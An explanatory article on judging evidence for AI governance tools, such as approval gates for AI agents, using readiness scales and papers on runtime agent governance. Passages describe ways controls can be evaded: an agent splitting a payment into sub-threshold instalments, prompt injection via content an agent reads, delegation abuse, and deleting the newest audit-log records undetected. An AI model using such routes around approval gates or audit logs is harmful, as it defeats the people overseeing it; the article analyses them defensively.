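# How to judge evidence for claims about AI governance products: designs, prototypes and systems proven in use

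## What do "reference architecture", "prototype" and "production-validated" mean?

AI governance products are tools, services and methods that people sell or publish to control, check, document or oversee AI systems. They include software that blocks risky actions, output monitors, audit logs, bias tests and compliance platforms. Companies, university researchers and public bodies all make them. Some exist only as a diagram in a paper, while others run every day inside large firms, yet their makers describe nearly all of them with the same few terms, such as "validated", "certified" and "production-ready". Anyone evaluating a product has to work out what its label means before asking whether the evidence supports it.

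An approval gate for AI agents can illustrate these three terms. An agent is an AI system that acts through other software, such as by sending email, editing files or moving money. The gate sits between the agent and that software, holds any action that a rule marks as risky, and releases it once a person approves.

Suppose the gate begins as a diagram. Boxes stand for the agent, the rule check, the human approver, the log and a bank's payment system, and arrows show what may pass between them. A careful reader can trace the arrows to see whether the design gives the agent a route to the payment system that avoids the gate. But the diagram doesn't show how long a payment would wait, or whether the agent at a real bank would have an old password that opens another route.

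Next, a developer writes a few hundred lines of demo code. A scripted agent asks to pay an invented supplier, the gate holds the request, the developer clicks "approve", and a mock payment system prints a receipt. This shows that the mechanism can be built, at least at this size, and how it handles the dozen requests in the script. Nobody knows yet what happens when a thousand requests arrive in an hour, or when the approver is away.

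Then a bank puts the gate in front of its real transactions. Six months of records can show how many payments the gate held, how long each one waited, how often approvers refused, and whether the ledger contains any payment without a matching approval. But somebody has to collect and compare those records. Otherwise, the bank knows only that the gate runs and that nobody has noticed a problem yet.

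### Names for the stages

The diagram describes an architecture, and *Software, systems and enterprise — Architecture description* (2022), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and two partner bodies, distinguishes such a description from the architecture itself. A running gate has an architecture even if nobody has drawn it, and a diagram can describe its system incorrectly.

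A *reference architecture* is a reusable design that sets out which parts a system should have and how they should interact. The US Defense Department's *Reference Architecture Description* (DoD CIO, 2010) defines it as an authoritative source of information on a subject area that "guides and constrains the instantiations of multiple architectures and solutions". To instantiate the gate's design, a bank replaces the box marked "approver" with, say, the duty officer on its treasury desk, and the box marked "log" with a particular database. The department calls the result a solution architecture, which is still a design that someone has yet to build.

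DoD CIO asks for five elements in reference architectures that apply across the whole department: a strategic purpose, principles, technical positions (the standards that a solution must follow), patterns (general models of how the parts relate) and a vocabulary. The list does not include test results. The definition is not binding outside the department, and the same document notes that the term has various meanings in information technology and "very little common guidance". An international standard may make its use more consistent. ISO's *Enterprise, systems and software — Reference architectures*, which lists artificial intelligence and banking among its fields of application, was still a draft in June 2026.

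Demo code can be either of two things, depending on what its author wants from it. A *reference implementation* is working code for all or part of a reference architecture, and its author writes it to show that the design can be built. NIST's *Reference Implementation*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, applies the term more narrowly, to implementations of a standard. Such code serves as a definitive reading of what the standard requires. It can also confirm that the standard is implementable, and help people check their conformance tests or try out whether other implementations work together. On quality NIST promises nothing: the code may be as good as something a company would sell, or it may not. (NIST warns in NIST's *Glossary* that readers should not take its entries as official or preferred definitions, so even this is one usage among several.)

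A *prototype* is a working model built to find something out. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, defines it in its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) as a physical or virtual model for evaluating the feasibility or utility of a technology, process, concept or system. Unlike a reference implementation, which is meant for others to copy or compare against, a prototype can be discarded once its builders have learned what they needed. The word doesn't specify where the model was tested, so "working prototype" can oversell a product. "Only a prototype" can also undersell one, because GAO uses the word even for fully functional prototypes that engineers demonstrate in an operational environment, meaning the real setting of use.

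A *pilot* is a limited trial with real users or real data. Australian Treasury's *Evaluating pilot programs* (2025) distinguishes pilots from established programmes because they try out a particular approach in a particular situation to help decide whether to invest more. Evaluators look at how the implementation went, whether there is early evidence of promise, and whether the approach is feasible and could scale. For US federal AI, pilot status also has a legal consequence. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for agencies, requires testing, impact assessment and monitoring for "high-impact" AI, roughly AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. OMB's April 2025 memorandum exempts pilots from those minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief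 AI officer certifies and tracks them. The agency should still apply the practices where practicable, and people who may deal with the AI should be able to opt out where possible. A completed federal pilot may therefore have legitimately skipped checks required for full deployment.

"Production" can also confuse readers because it has two meanings. Software engineers use it for the live environment, with real users and real data. GAO, whose guide grew out of work on weapons and spacecraft, uses it for manufacturing and has a separate phase, operation, for when people use the product. A "production-ready" missile part is therefore ready to be manufactured, while a "production-ready" approval gate is supposedly ready to handle a bank's live payments. A *production system* is one that already handles them.

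The federal government's term is "deployed". OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), which explains how agencies should list their AI in an annual public inventory, counts a use as operational if it is "actively authorized or utilized to support the functions or mission of an agency". Because of the "or", a system that officials have authorised but nobody has used would seem to qualify.

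"Production-validated" has no standard definition. A workable one is that measurements from real use show that the product does its stated job in a named setting, version and period. A bank that calls its gate production-validated should be able to say, for example, that version 2.3 handled every outgoing supplier payment from January to June, and that a comparison of the ledger with the approval log found no payment above the limit without an approval. If the bank then swaps in a more capable agent or extends the gate to securities trades, the measurements remain good evidence about January to June, but they describe a system the bank no longer runs.

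### What "validated" and "works" can mean

Engineers usually distinguish the "validated" in that label from "verified". *Verification* checks that a system meets its specification, and *validation* checks that it serves its intended use. Suppose the gate is specified to hold every payment above 10,000 dollars. A tester sends payments of 9,999, 10,000 and 10,001 dollars, and the gate passes verification because it holds only the last one. Then the agent, after a few delays, pays a fraudulent invoice for 36,000 dollars in four instalments of 9,000. The gate still meets its specification, but it has failed to put a person between the agent and large losses, which is what the bank wanted it for, and only validation would have caught the problem.

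Published sources use "validated" more loosely than this. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar line for AI systems, where testing establishes that the code functions and gives the expected outputs, and validation checks whether performance meets the thresholds for deployment, including fairness and regulatory ones. For governance tools, however, the paper looks for any kind of validation of usability or effectiveness, which can include a hypothetical case study. DoD CIO lists support for validating solutions against a reference architecture as one of the architecture's benefits, but that check compares a system with a design, which is much closer to verification. A vendor could call its gate "validated" in any of these senses without lying, but a buyer who takes this to mean that the gate stops bad payments is assuming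 more than the vendor claimed.

*Usability* is how easily the intended users can apply a tool. *Effectiveness* is how far using the tool causes the outcome it promises in a given setting. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, take both definitions from the wider literature on evaluation, and repeat a remark from earlier work on human-computer interaction that a tool can be usable but useless. For example, a bank's approval gate might show approvers a clean screen with a single green button. They may clear each payment request in two seconds and report that they like the product, but if they are not reading the requests, the gate adds a step without stopping bad payments.

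Berman and colleagues place *efficacy*, success under ideal experimental conditions, between the two. The question in an efficacy study is "can the RAI tool work?" (RAI stands for responsible AI), and in an effectiveness study it is "when used, is the RAI tool impactful?". One laboratory session can therefore be good evidence of usability but poor evidence of effectiveness. If bank staff handle realistic payment requests on a familiar computer, their difficulties with the screen will probably be the ones they would have at work. Their judgement may differ, because the laboratory has no month-end backlog and no colleague on the phone asking where the money is.

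Showing that the gate is effective also requires a comparison, because effectiveness is a claim about cause. If losses from wrong payments fall by half after the gate goes live, but the bank tightened its supplier checks in the same month, either change could have caused the fall. To separate their effects, the bank could assign the gate to some payment teams at random, or compare how losses change in teams with and without it. Even a sound result from the bank might not apply to a hospital's purchasing office. Laboratory studies tend to establish cause more confidently than field studies, but under less realistic conditions.

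Whether a product is "production-validated" also depends on what the seller says it does. If the seller promises that the gate holds large payments until someone approves them, logs and a ledger can show whether it does. But these records can't show whether the gate lowers losses, no matter how many months they cover.

### Seven kinds of claim

Most claims that sellers and authors make about a governance product fall into seven categories. The figures for the approval gate are invented.

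| Claim | What it means for the approval gate | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| It is well designed | No route from agent to payments avoids the gate, and a crash leaves payments on hold | Expert review of the design; analysis of attacks and failures |
| Someone has built it | Code exists that holds and releases requests | The code, running on a stranger's machine |
| It performs in tests | It holds 98 of 100 risky test payments and 3 of 100 harmless ones | Results, with the test set, version and conditions |
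| It is in use | A bank sends live payments through it | Usage records; confirmation from the bank |
| It causes the promised outcome | The bank loses less to wrong payments than it would without the gate | A comparison with similar payments outside the gate |
| It conforms to a standard | The log keeps the fields, for the period, that the standard requires | Assessment against the standard's clauses, sometimes by an outside certifier |
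| An organisation is ready to run it | The bank has trained approvers, a fallback, and a named person who accepts the risk | Training records, drills, a signature |

Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next, because each claim depends on something the earlier evidence did not cover. A design review examines the routes on the diagram, but a programmer can add another by leaving a test password in place. Test results depend on which payments the tester includes, and a tester who sends only single payments will not learn how the product handles an invoice paid in four instalments. Use depends on the customer's reasons, and a bank may have installed the gate to satisfy its auditors. The outcome depends on whether approvers review payments carefully. Conformity means that the product meets written requirements, and a log can meet all of them even if the approvals it records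 were careless.

Readiness depends on the organisation using the product, so two banks could install identical copies of the gate and only one be ready for it. The practices that OMB requires for high-impact AI give an idea of what readiness involves: periodic training for operators, monitoring that can detect unforeseen circumstances or a changed context, a fail-safe where practicable, a way for people affected by a decision to appeal, and a signature from the person who accepts the risk.

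Technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale from basic principles to proven operation, put some of the seven in order, but the seven as a whole don't form a scale on which each step implies the ones before it. If a gate is in use, we can infer that it exists, but not that it has passed any test. A gate that cuts losses may still fail a standard because it deletes its logs too early.

Readers can also ask for more evidence than a claim needs. Human-computer interaction researchers reviewed by Berman and colleagues argue that the claim should determine the method of evaluation, and that an early sketch of a new idea need not face the same evaluation as a working prototype. Someone who publishes a diagram and claims only that the design closes a certain gap should support that claim with an argument. Demanding six months of loss figures from that person is as much an error as accepting a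 diagram when a claim requires those figures.

The labels people most often confuse are "deployed" and "validated", and the federal inventory records them separately. OMB has one field for a use's stage of development. For high-impact uses that are fully deployed, it also asks whether the agency tested the use before deployment, whether an independent review took place, whether there is a process for ongoing monitoring and whether operators receive sufficient training. An agency can truthfully report that a use is deployed and answer "no" to all four questions.

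*Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, a 2026 study by the Washington research institute Brookings, found that 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, including 445 high-impact ones. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about risk measures. Agencies may have run tests without reporting them, since they fill in the inventories themselves and some offices are unsure what to report. Still, an outsider who knows such a system is in daily use can't tell whether anyone checked that it works. Conversely, the results of a demanding trial at a bank remain valid even if the gate that passed it then goes unused because the bank changed its payment software or ran out of budget.

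## What can a reference architecture prove?

A reader can find flaws in a reference architecture before anyone builds it. Besides looking for a way around the approval gate, they can check whether the design addresses each threat its author lists, whether its rules are consistent, whether the parts could be built and run fast enough, and whether a tester could tell if a finished system had broken a requirement. But they can't tell from the design alone whether the gate would stop bad payments at a particular bank.

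*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives readers enough detail to try all of these checks. It describes a control system for agents that work inside a company's email, documents and databases, states the system's main rules formally, and reports tests of a small reference implementation.

### The five-plane design

A "plane" is a layer of a company's computing that can permit or block an action. Most companies already have four: the network, the identity system that issues credentials, the endpoints (the machines that run the software) and the data stores. Tallam objects that each layer decides separately, using only part of the relevant information. Suppose an agent reads a confidential report and then emails an outside supplier. Each step is permitted on its own, so no layer blocks it, but together the two steps can leak the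 report.

Tallam adds a reasoning plane, which has information about the agent's plan, its history in the session and the people or agents it acts for. This plane makes one decision, and the other four planes carry it out. It can intervene at seven points, from when the agent forms a plan to when the system records the result. It can allow, deny, pause, defer, modify or roll back an action, escalate it to a person, or narrow the agent's permissions.

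Permissions pass along a delegation chain. A treasurer might let an assistant agent read invoices, draft payments and email suppliers, and the assistant might give a second agent permission only to read invoices. Each delegation may drop permissions but never add any, and no permission may outlast the one it came from. If *K*ᵢ is the set of unexpired permissions at step *i*, the last agent in the chain can use only those in every set:

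*K\** = *K*₀ ∩ *K*₁ ∩ … ∩ *K*ₙ

Someone who hijacks the second agent can therefore read invoices but can't pay them. The reasoning plane also signs a record of every decision and links the records, so an auditor can tell if one is missing.

### Checks that need only the text

Tallam lists seven threats:

- instructions hidden in content that the agent reads
- harmful sequences of permitted actions
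- connectors that give more access than a task needs
- routes around an approval rule
- abuse of delegation
- missing audit evidence
- permitted changes that together wreck a business process

A table matches each threat Tallam chose to consider to at least one countermeasure. But Tallam leaves out attacks that overload the system and models that give wrong answers within their authority, and assumes that nobody has taken over the reasoning plane.

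The defences against four of the seven threats in the same table rely partly on the reasoning plane inspecting the agent's plan before any step runs. Tallam acknowledges that few agent runtimes (the software that runs an agent's working loop) let outside software do this, although all of them let it intervene when the agent acts. A company whose runtime doesn't allow plan inspection might get only one of the seven intervention points. It could still block some attacks there, but it wouldn't have the full protection shown in the table.

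Readers can also test whether the rules are consistent with each other. Tallam says that the decision procedure always gives the same answer for the same delegation chain, proposed action, policy and session state, which would let an auditor replay an old decision and spot tampering. However, the procedure begins by removing expired permissions, so its answer also depends on the time. If an auditor replays last month's approval after the permission has expired, the procedure will return a denial. The record format has no field for the session state either. Adding the time and the session state to each record would probably fix both problems, and it is much easier to do now than after a bank has stored a year of records it can't replay.

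A third check is to work through an attack on paper. In one of Tallam's examples, a company requires human approval for refunds above a threshold, and a support agent could avoid the rule by issuing several small credits. Tallam would require approval for any action that pays money out, whatever command the agent uses. This stops the splitting, but even a five-dollar credit then needs approval. The company could restore the threshold if its policy also added up the credits in each session. Otherwise it would have to handle many more approval requests, and Tallam warns that people approve requests automatically when they get too many without context. A reader can find this trade-off in the text, but can't learn from it how a particular support team would behave.

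Some of the requirements are easy to test, such as the rule that any action that sends information outside the company must go to a person. A tester can try an email, then a calendar invitation to an outside guest, which is Tallam's example of a route that a rule about email would miss. Others are too vague for any system to fail. Tallam wants a company's existing security and platform teams to be able to run the system, and proposes measuring the extra work, but doesn't say how much would be too much. The paper also claims that better controls make agents more useful overall, because companies will deploy agents they would otherwise refuse. No design could establish this, because testing it requires observing what companies do.

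### What the test runs add

Tallam's code implements the part of the architecture that makes decisions and writes records, and simulates the agent and the four enforcement planes. Tallam states that the paper does not "report measurements of a deployed system". Although Tallam writes that the results "validate" the architecture's internal claims, most of this work is what engineers call verification, because it compares code with a specification.

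In the largest test, the program generated 5,000 random delegation chains up to six steps deep. The permissions it calculated matched the formal rule in all 5,000, and it rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a permission that the delegator didn't have. This method is called *property-based testing*. A programmer states a rule that should always hold, and software generates many inputs to look for one that breaks it. This often catches mistakes in cases a programmer wouldn't think to write down.

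A *formal proof* would cover every possible input. The rule is easy to prove, since intersecting one set with another can never add a member. Proving that the code follows the rule is much harder, and the tests don't do it. Tallam calls them "property-based testing, not formal verification". If the code mishandled one chain in every 1,700, it would still have about a 5% chance of passing 5,000 random trials. That estimate applies only to chains like the ones the generator produces. An attacker will look for cases outside that range, such as a chain of ten steps or a permission that expires halfway through a decision.

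Of the two results of 5,000 out of 5,000, the rejected attempts are the better evidence. If every delegation obeys the rule against adding permissions, each agent's set of permissions is contained in the one before it, so the intersection of the whole chain is the last set. A faulty program that checked only the last agent's permissions would therefore get the right answer on every valid chain. The rejected attempts show that the program enforces the rule that makes this shortcut safe.

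Tallam also timed the decisions, using a policy of 32 clauses and 20,000 repetitions. The abstract gives the speed as "single-digit microseconds", or millionths of a second, but the detailed results don't quite agree:

| Steps in the delegation chain | Mean decision time (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 15.4 |

Two of the five means have double digits, and in the body of the paper Tallam correctly gives a range of roughly 5 to 15 microseconds. The discrepancy doesn't affect feasibility, since even seven decisions at the slowest mean would take about 0.11 milliseconds, and Tallam expects an agent's action to take at least 100 milliseconds. More oddly, a chain of one step took more than twice as long as a chain of four, although the work should grow with length. The program may have been warming up, or longer chains may have left so few permissions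 that it could refuse early. Tallam doesn't explain this, so the figures are best read as an order of magnitude.

More importantly, the benchmark timed only the decision step, which is the fastest part of the design. Tallam estimates that issuing a short-lived credential takes tens of milliseconds and that a live check on a machine takes tens to hundreds. These delays are thousands of times longer than the one the benchmark measured, and the code only simulates the systems that would cause them. The benchmark shows that the decision step is very unlikely to slow an agent down, but a buyer still doesn't know how long an employee would wait.

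Another test concerned auditors who have only some of the records. Tallam wants them to work out an outer limit on what the agent did, which should tighten as they find more records. Over 1,000 synthetic workflows, Tallam reports that the limit always included everything the agent had really done and "never shrank" as records were added. The second result contradicts the requirement that the limit tighten, though perhaps this is only a slip in the wording. Even so, a useless program that always answered "the agent may have done anything" would meet Tallam's formal definition. Ruling that out requires measuring how tight the limits are. Tallam proposes this measurement but reports no result for it.

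Finally, Tallam tested the code against two of the seven threats. The program blocked the agent that read a confidential document and then tried to send a message outside, and it blocked a sub-agent that tried to exceed its permissions. The tests of the log relate to a third threat, missing audit evidence. Tallam gives only a written argument for the other four.

### Why the log missed one deletion in eight or nine

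Tallam's most informative result is the one that fell short of 100%, in a test of whether a hash chain reveals deleted records. A *hash* is a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data, and in a hash chain each record contains the fingerprint of the record before it. If someone deletes record 5, the fingerprint in record 6 doesn't match record 4, so an auditor can detect the deletion. Deleting the last record leaves no mismatch, because no record follows it. In each of 2,000 trials, Tallam's program deleted one randomly chosen record from a log, and the hash chain alone revealed 88.2% of the deletions. Detection rose to 100% when the test added an attestation of the chain's head, which is a separate statement of what the newest record should be.

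Tallam explains that the missed deletions were exactly those that removed the end of the log, but doesn't report how long the logs were. The following estimate of their length is not Tallam's. In a log of *n* records, a random deletion hits the last one with probability 1/*n*, so a bare chain should miss a share of 1/*n*. A miss rate of 11.8% gives *n* = 1/0.118, or about 8.5, so the test logs probably had eight or nine records if they were all the same length. If the lengths varied, 1/*n* averaged about 0.118.

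| Records in the log | Detection if the deletion is random | Detection if the attacker picks the last record |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 8 | 87.5% | 0% |
| 9 | 88.9% | 0% |
| 100 | 99% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 0% |

The 88.2% therefore reflects the length of the test logs. With logs of 10,000 records, the same code would have scored 99.99% without being any safer, because attackers don't choose at random which records to delete. Someone who has just pushed through a fraudulent payment wants to remove the newest record, and a bare chain never reveals that deletion. To hide an older payment, the attacker can delete its record and all the later ones, which also leaves no visible break.

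The 100% result also has conditions. Tallam calls for periodic attestation, so records written since the last attestation remain exposed. If a bank attests the head every hour, an attacker could remove up to an hour of payment records. The result also depends on the attacker being unable to suppress the attestation or steal the signing key, and Tallam acknowledges both risks. As another defence, each enforcement plane in the full design signs its own note about an action, with a reference to the main record. If the bank kept those notes somewhere else, it might be able to use them to detect that the main record was missing, but Tallam reports no trial of this.

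### "Production" and "standard" in a title

The word "production" in Tallam's title describes the agents that the design is meant to govern, and isn't evidence that anyone has used the design. The paper's section on "production agent workflows" describes a bank, a health system, a software team and a support desk, but these are invented settings in which Tallam reasons through possible attacks. Tallam doesn't claim that they prove the design secure. Still, someone who sees only the title and the phrase "case studies" could easily think the bank is real.

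In *Building a Production-Ready AI Governance Stack (Part 3/3)*, a post on a website for software developers, Fuzentry sets out an architecture with five layers: a router that every request must pass through, a policy engine, signed storage, a public page for checking records, and analytics. In a note near the top, Fuzentry calls the architecture and code examples "conceptual frameworks for educational purposes". By the end, it describes the implementation approaches as "proven", but reports no test results, users or measurements.

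The code fragments are still specific enough to check. The router blocks a request only if the policy engine returns exactly "DENY", so a rule that returns "deny" in lower case would let the request through. A safer router would run only requests marked "ALLOW". Fuzentry also promises that auditors can replay a refusal, but the stored proof contains only a hash of the request, and nobody can reconstruct a request from its hash. The system would need to store the original as well. These faults are ordinary in teaching material and a programmer could fix them quickly, but the code isn't "production-ready" as it stands. Some of the advice is sound. Fuzentry recommends that companies first run the gate in a mode that allows every request and logs the ones it would have blocked. Those logs would start to provide the evidence that the post lacks.

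A document can also seem more authoritative because of where it is published. *AI Governance Verified* (Hillier, 2026) proposes what it repeatedly calls a "standard" for attesting that an organisation governs its AI agents. Hillier, who works for a company called Certisyn, published the proposal through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The proposal defines three maturity levels. An organisation is "Documented" if it has written policies and an inventory, "Operational" if it also exercises its controls, and "Adversarial-ready" if its governance withstands attacks and failures. The levels require at least three, six and twelve months of evidence respectively. They are grades for organisations that might adopt the scheme, and the document names no organisation that has reached any level.

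Hillier's document is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can write. According to the IETF's *Internet-Drafts* page, drafts have "no formal status" and the opinions in them belong to their authors alone. They don't necessarily have any standing in the IETF unless, for example, a working group adopts them or the IETF approves them for publication in its RFC series. The file names of adopted drafts typically start with "draft-ietf" and the working group's name, but this one starts with "draft-hillier-certisyn", which suggests that no working group has adopted it. Its official listing shows no RFC stream, and the draft will expire on 13 February 2027 unless Hillier replaces it.

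None of this makes the proposal wrong. RFC 9943, which Hillier cites, was itself an IETF working group draft until it became an RFC in June 2026. The more substantive problem is that Hillier promises attestations that outsiders can independently reconstruct, but leaves out the scoring method. Outsiders could ask the operator to run its software twice and compare the results, but they couldn't build their own version from the text and expect its results to match.

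### Why publish an architecture at all?

Tallam, Fuzentry and Hillier wrote down what their systems should do, which made it possible to find the faults above. A vendor that says only that its product "secures AI agents" gives a critic much less to check. Architectures can also give builders a common vocabulary and show them where their products need to connect.

The best-documented example comes from ordinary computer security, where "zero trust" is the principle that a system should check each request for access, even when it comes from inside the company's network. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) describes how NIST's cybersecurity centre worked with 24 technology providers to build 19 example systems from commercial products. One obstacle it lists is the lack of a common language for zero trust, across the field and within organisations.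 Its reference architecture names the component that decides on access and the one that enforces the decision, so a buyer can ask two vendors which of these their products provide.

The architecture also made it easier to identify what was missing. It requires checks on both the machine that requests a file and the machine that holds it. In the first phase, two of the builds turned away unknown users and unhealthy laptops, but neither checked the identity or health of the machine that held the file. Borchert and colleagues could report this specific gap because the diagram included that check.

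Building the examples revealed problems that a diagram couldn't. Many products in the first phase didn't work together without custom changes. In a later build, one security product could collect warnings from another but couldn't send its own back. Where a system had several decision points, they typically didn't share information, so one might have data showing that a laptop broke the rules while another had data showing that its user had behaved suspiciously.

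This matters for Tallam's design, which needs a single decision point to direct the network, identity, endpoint and data products that a company already owns. Tallam simulated those layers, so the tests couldn't show whether real products would work together this way. The NIST project dealt with conventional office systems, and a company that chose all its software for a new agent might have less trouble. Even so, anyone who wants to sell a product based on the five planes should expect integration to be a large part of the work.

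NIST's centre presents the builds as demonstrations of what the contributed technology can do, and it "does not certify, validate, or endorse products or services". Borchert and colleagues also tell organisations to do their own full risk assessment before adopting the recommendations. A vendor whose product appears in one of the 19 builds can truthfully say that it took part in a NIST demonstration, but not that NIST validated the product.

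## How do readiness scales grade a technology, and do they fit AI?

A product that took part in a NIST demonstration is past the design stage but may still need a lot of work. Engineers grade such stages of development with the nine *technology readiness levels* (TRLs). A NASA researcher devised an early version with seven levels in 1974. GAO reports that NASA and the US Defense Department have widely used readiness assessments since the 1990s, mainly to decide whether a new part is mature enough to build into a larger system.

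The table paraphrases the Department of Defense's definitions and condenses the evidence that GAO lists for each level. It draws on GAO's separate lists for hardware and software.

| Level | What has happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have observed the basic principles | Published research that states them |
| 2 | Someone has formulated a concept or application | Papers that analyse the application; small pieces of code |
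| 3 | Analysis and experiments support the critical function | Laboratory measurements compared with predictions; algorithms running in a laboratory |
| 4 | The parts work together in a laboratory | Tests of a rough assembly, or a stand-alone prototype that solves a full-scale artificial problem |
| 5 | The parts work in a relevant environment | Tests in a simulated version of the real setting, with an account of how the two differ |
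| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | Results from a prototype close to its final form, including throughput, reliability and security interfaces |
| 7 | A prototype works in an operational environment | Critical properties measured against requirements in the real setting; a record of problems |
| 8 | The finished system has passed its tests | Results for the final configuration under the expected range of conditions; published documentation |
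| 9 | The finished system has worked in real missions | Operational test reports; records that confirm success in use |

The levels rank a test by how closely the tested object and its surroundings resemble the finished product in real use, so a perfect score on an easy laboratory test doesn't raise a product above level 4. Tallam's code for the five-plane design would probably rate level 3, because it only simulated the agent and the systems around it.

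The evidence GAO asks for on software becomes less demanding near the top of the scale. At level 8, GAO lists test results under the expected range of conditions for hardware, but published documentation, an update schedule and measurements of spare computing resources for software. A vendor could have all three software items without running a hard test. GAO acknowledges that engineers have not always understood what software must demonstrate at each level. Anyone buying an approval gate would benefit from also asking for test results like those GAO lists for hardware.

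### From level 6 to level 7

GAO defines a *relevant environment* as a test setting that simulates the most important and most stressing aspects of real use. A bank could bring its approval gate to level 6 by copying its payment system, replaying a busy month of old payments through the copy, and having its own staff approve or refuse them. A test with only ten payments a day wouldn't count, because it would leave out the month-end rush.

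To reach level 7, the bank has to run live payments through the gate. This exposes the gate to conditions that nobody thought to reproduce in earlier tests, such as a supplier changing bank details halfway through an order.

GAO generally considers a technology mature enough to integrate at level 7, though it accepts level 6 for some space technology because testing in space is impractical. The US law that GAO cites requires only the equivalent of level 6 before a major defence programme can enter full development: an official must certify, after an independent review, that the programme's technology has worked in a relevant environment. Two officials could therefore both call a technology "mature" and mean different levels.

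The test for level 7 also differs between versions of the scale. The European Commission's *Technology readiness levels (TRL)* (2014) and the US Defense Department both specify an "operational environment". The US Department of Energy, which applies the scale to plants that treat radioactive waste, specifies a full-scale prototype in a *relevant* environment. Its engineers can reach level 7 with substitutes for the waste, then run the finished plant on real waste at level 8. The National Academies' *Table of Technology Readiness Levels* has wording similar to the Department of Energy's and cites GAO's guide as its source, although the guide's main table says "operational". ECSS (2017), the standards body for Europe's space industry, defines level 7 as a model that demonstrates performance "for the operational environment", which doesn't require testing it there.

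A vendor that advertises "TRL 7" should therefore say whose definition it used and where the test took place. Information about the test matters more, because a buyer who knows what happened in it doesn't need the TRL number.

### How GAO assesses readiness

An assessment begins by identifying the system's *critical technologies*. GAO uses this term for anything that is new, or used in a new way, and that the system needs to meet its requirements within budget and on time. The approval gate's database probably doesn't qualify, but a monitor that reads the agent's plans and looks for fraud does. A familiar part can also qualify if its use is new, such as a rules engine that has handled requests from human clerks for years and now receives a thousand an hour from an agent.

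A developer can make a system look mature by leaving its weakest technologies off the list of critical technologies. GAO found that the US Navy underrepresented the technical risk of its $126 billion Columbia-class submarine programme by not listing several technologies as critical in its 2015 assessment. The vendor of an approval gate could do the same by grading only the database and the login page.

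The assessors then gather test reports, requirements and design documents for each critical technology. GAO wants them to interview the people who ran the tests, and to check that the tested object and its surroundings were realistic enough for the level claimed. It also expects enough repetitions for statistically significant results. If the evidence falls short, the team can ask for more or decline to assign a level.

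GAO insists that the assessment team be independent, because the people closest to a project have reasons to be optimistic. Managers may need a promising technology to win funding, and contractors may overrate their own work before the government awards a contract. Managers can still correct factual errors and attach a written dissent, with evidence, to the report.

According to GAO, even a careful readiness assessment does not assign a risk level to a project or judge whether the project will meet its cost, schedule or performance goals. One technology at level 4 may need a month of routine work to reach level 5, while another may need a scientific breakthrough. Engineers have separate scales for how hard the next level will be to reach.

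### Does starting with mature technology help?

GAO argues that it does, and supports the argument with four products from a report it published in 1999:

| Product | Level of its key technologies at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant anti-armor submunition | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
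| Ford Jaguar car | 8 | None | None |

Overruns match immaturity in all four cases, but four cases are weak evidence. If maturity made no difference and two of the four projects were going to overrun anyway, the overruns would still fall on the two immature projects one time in six by chance. GAO also didn't choose the cases at random. The projects that went badly were both weapons, each with five new technologies in the table, while the satellite had one and the car had two. An ambitious military project may both start with immature technology and run late because it is complicated, has a single government customer and depends on yearly budgets. GAO notes that immaturity was only one of many causes of the Comanche's troubles, along with changes to its scope, funding and pace.

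Future Combat Systems, a US Army programme for 14 weapon systems and a shared information network, fits the same pattern. After five years and $12 billion of development, 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature. The government cancelled it in 2011. GAO blames the programme's cost, the Army's acquisition strategy and weak oversight, as well as the immature technologies.

The evidence from the Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft is less clear. None of its four initial critical technologies was mature when development began in 2004, but the Navy had a mature backup for each. GAO's guide reports that contract costs rose by $1.2 billion and that contractors expected a delay of 7 to 14 months, but elsewhere it says the programme met its official cost and schedule targets. Both could be true if the targets had enough slack. The backups probably helped, which suggests that an immature part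 does less damage when its users can manage without it. Similarly, a bank that can return to manual approval within an hour risks less by trying an unproven monitor.

These cases make it reasonable to worry about immature parts. But they show only an association, and a bank couldn't use them to estimate how much money it would save by waiting for a monitor to go from level 5 to level 7.

### A scale for machine learning

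*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts the scale to programs that learn their behaviour from data. Its ten levels start at 0, for theoretical work that may not involve any data. At level 1 researchers run small experiments on sample data, and at level 2 they use simulations or public benchmarks. At level 3 engineers make the code sturdy enough for a prototype, and at level 4 the team tries it on real data from a possible application. At level 5 the model becomes part of a larger process and passes from researchers to a product team, and projects often stall at this handover. At level 6 the code reaches the quality of a released product, and the remaining levels cover integration, final testing and monitored operation.

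The machine learning scale starts at 0, so its numbers don't match those of the ordinary scale. For example, *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) equates machine learning level 5 with ordinary level 6.

A project moves up only after a review, and the reviewers change as it matures. A research supervisor can approve level 0 alone. Software engineers join the panel at level 3, and at level 4 the review covers privacy, security and the quality of the real data. Projects can also move down. For example, a team that finds real data far messier than its benchmark might go back to research at level 2. Lavin and colleagues call these returns *switchbacks* and treat them as a normal part of development.

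The framework grades a whole system at the level of its least mature part. If the parts have levels *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the system's level is

*R* = min(*r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ)

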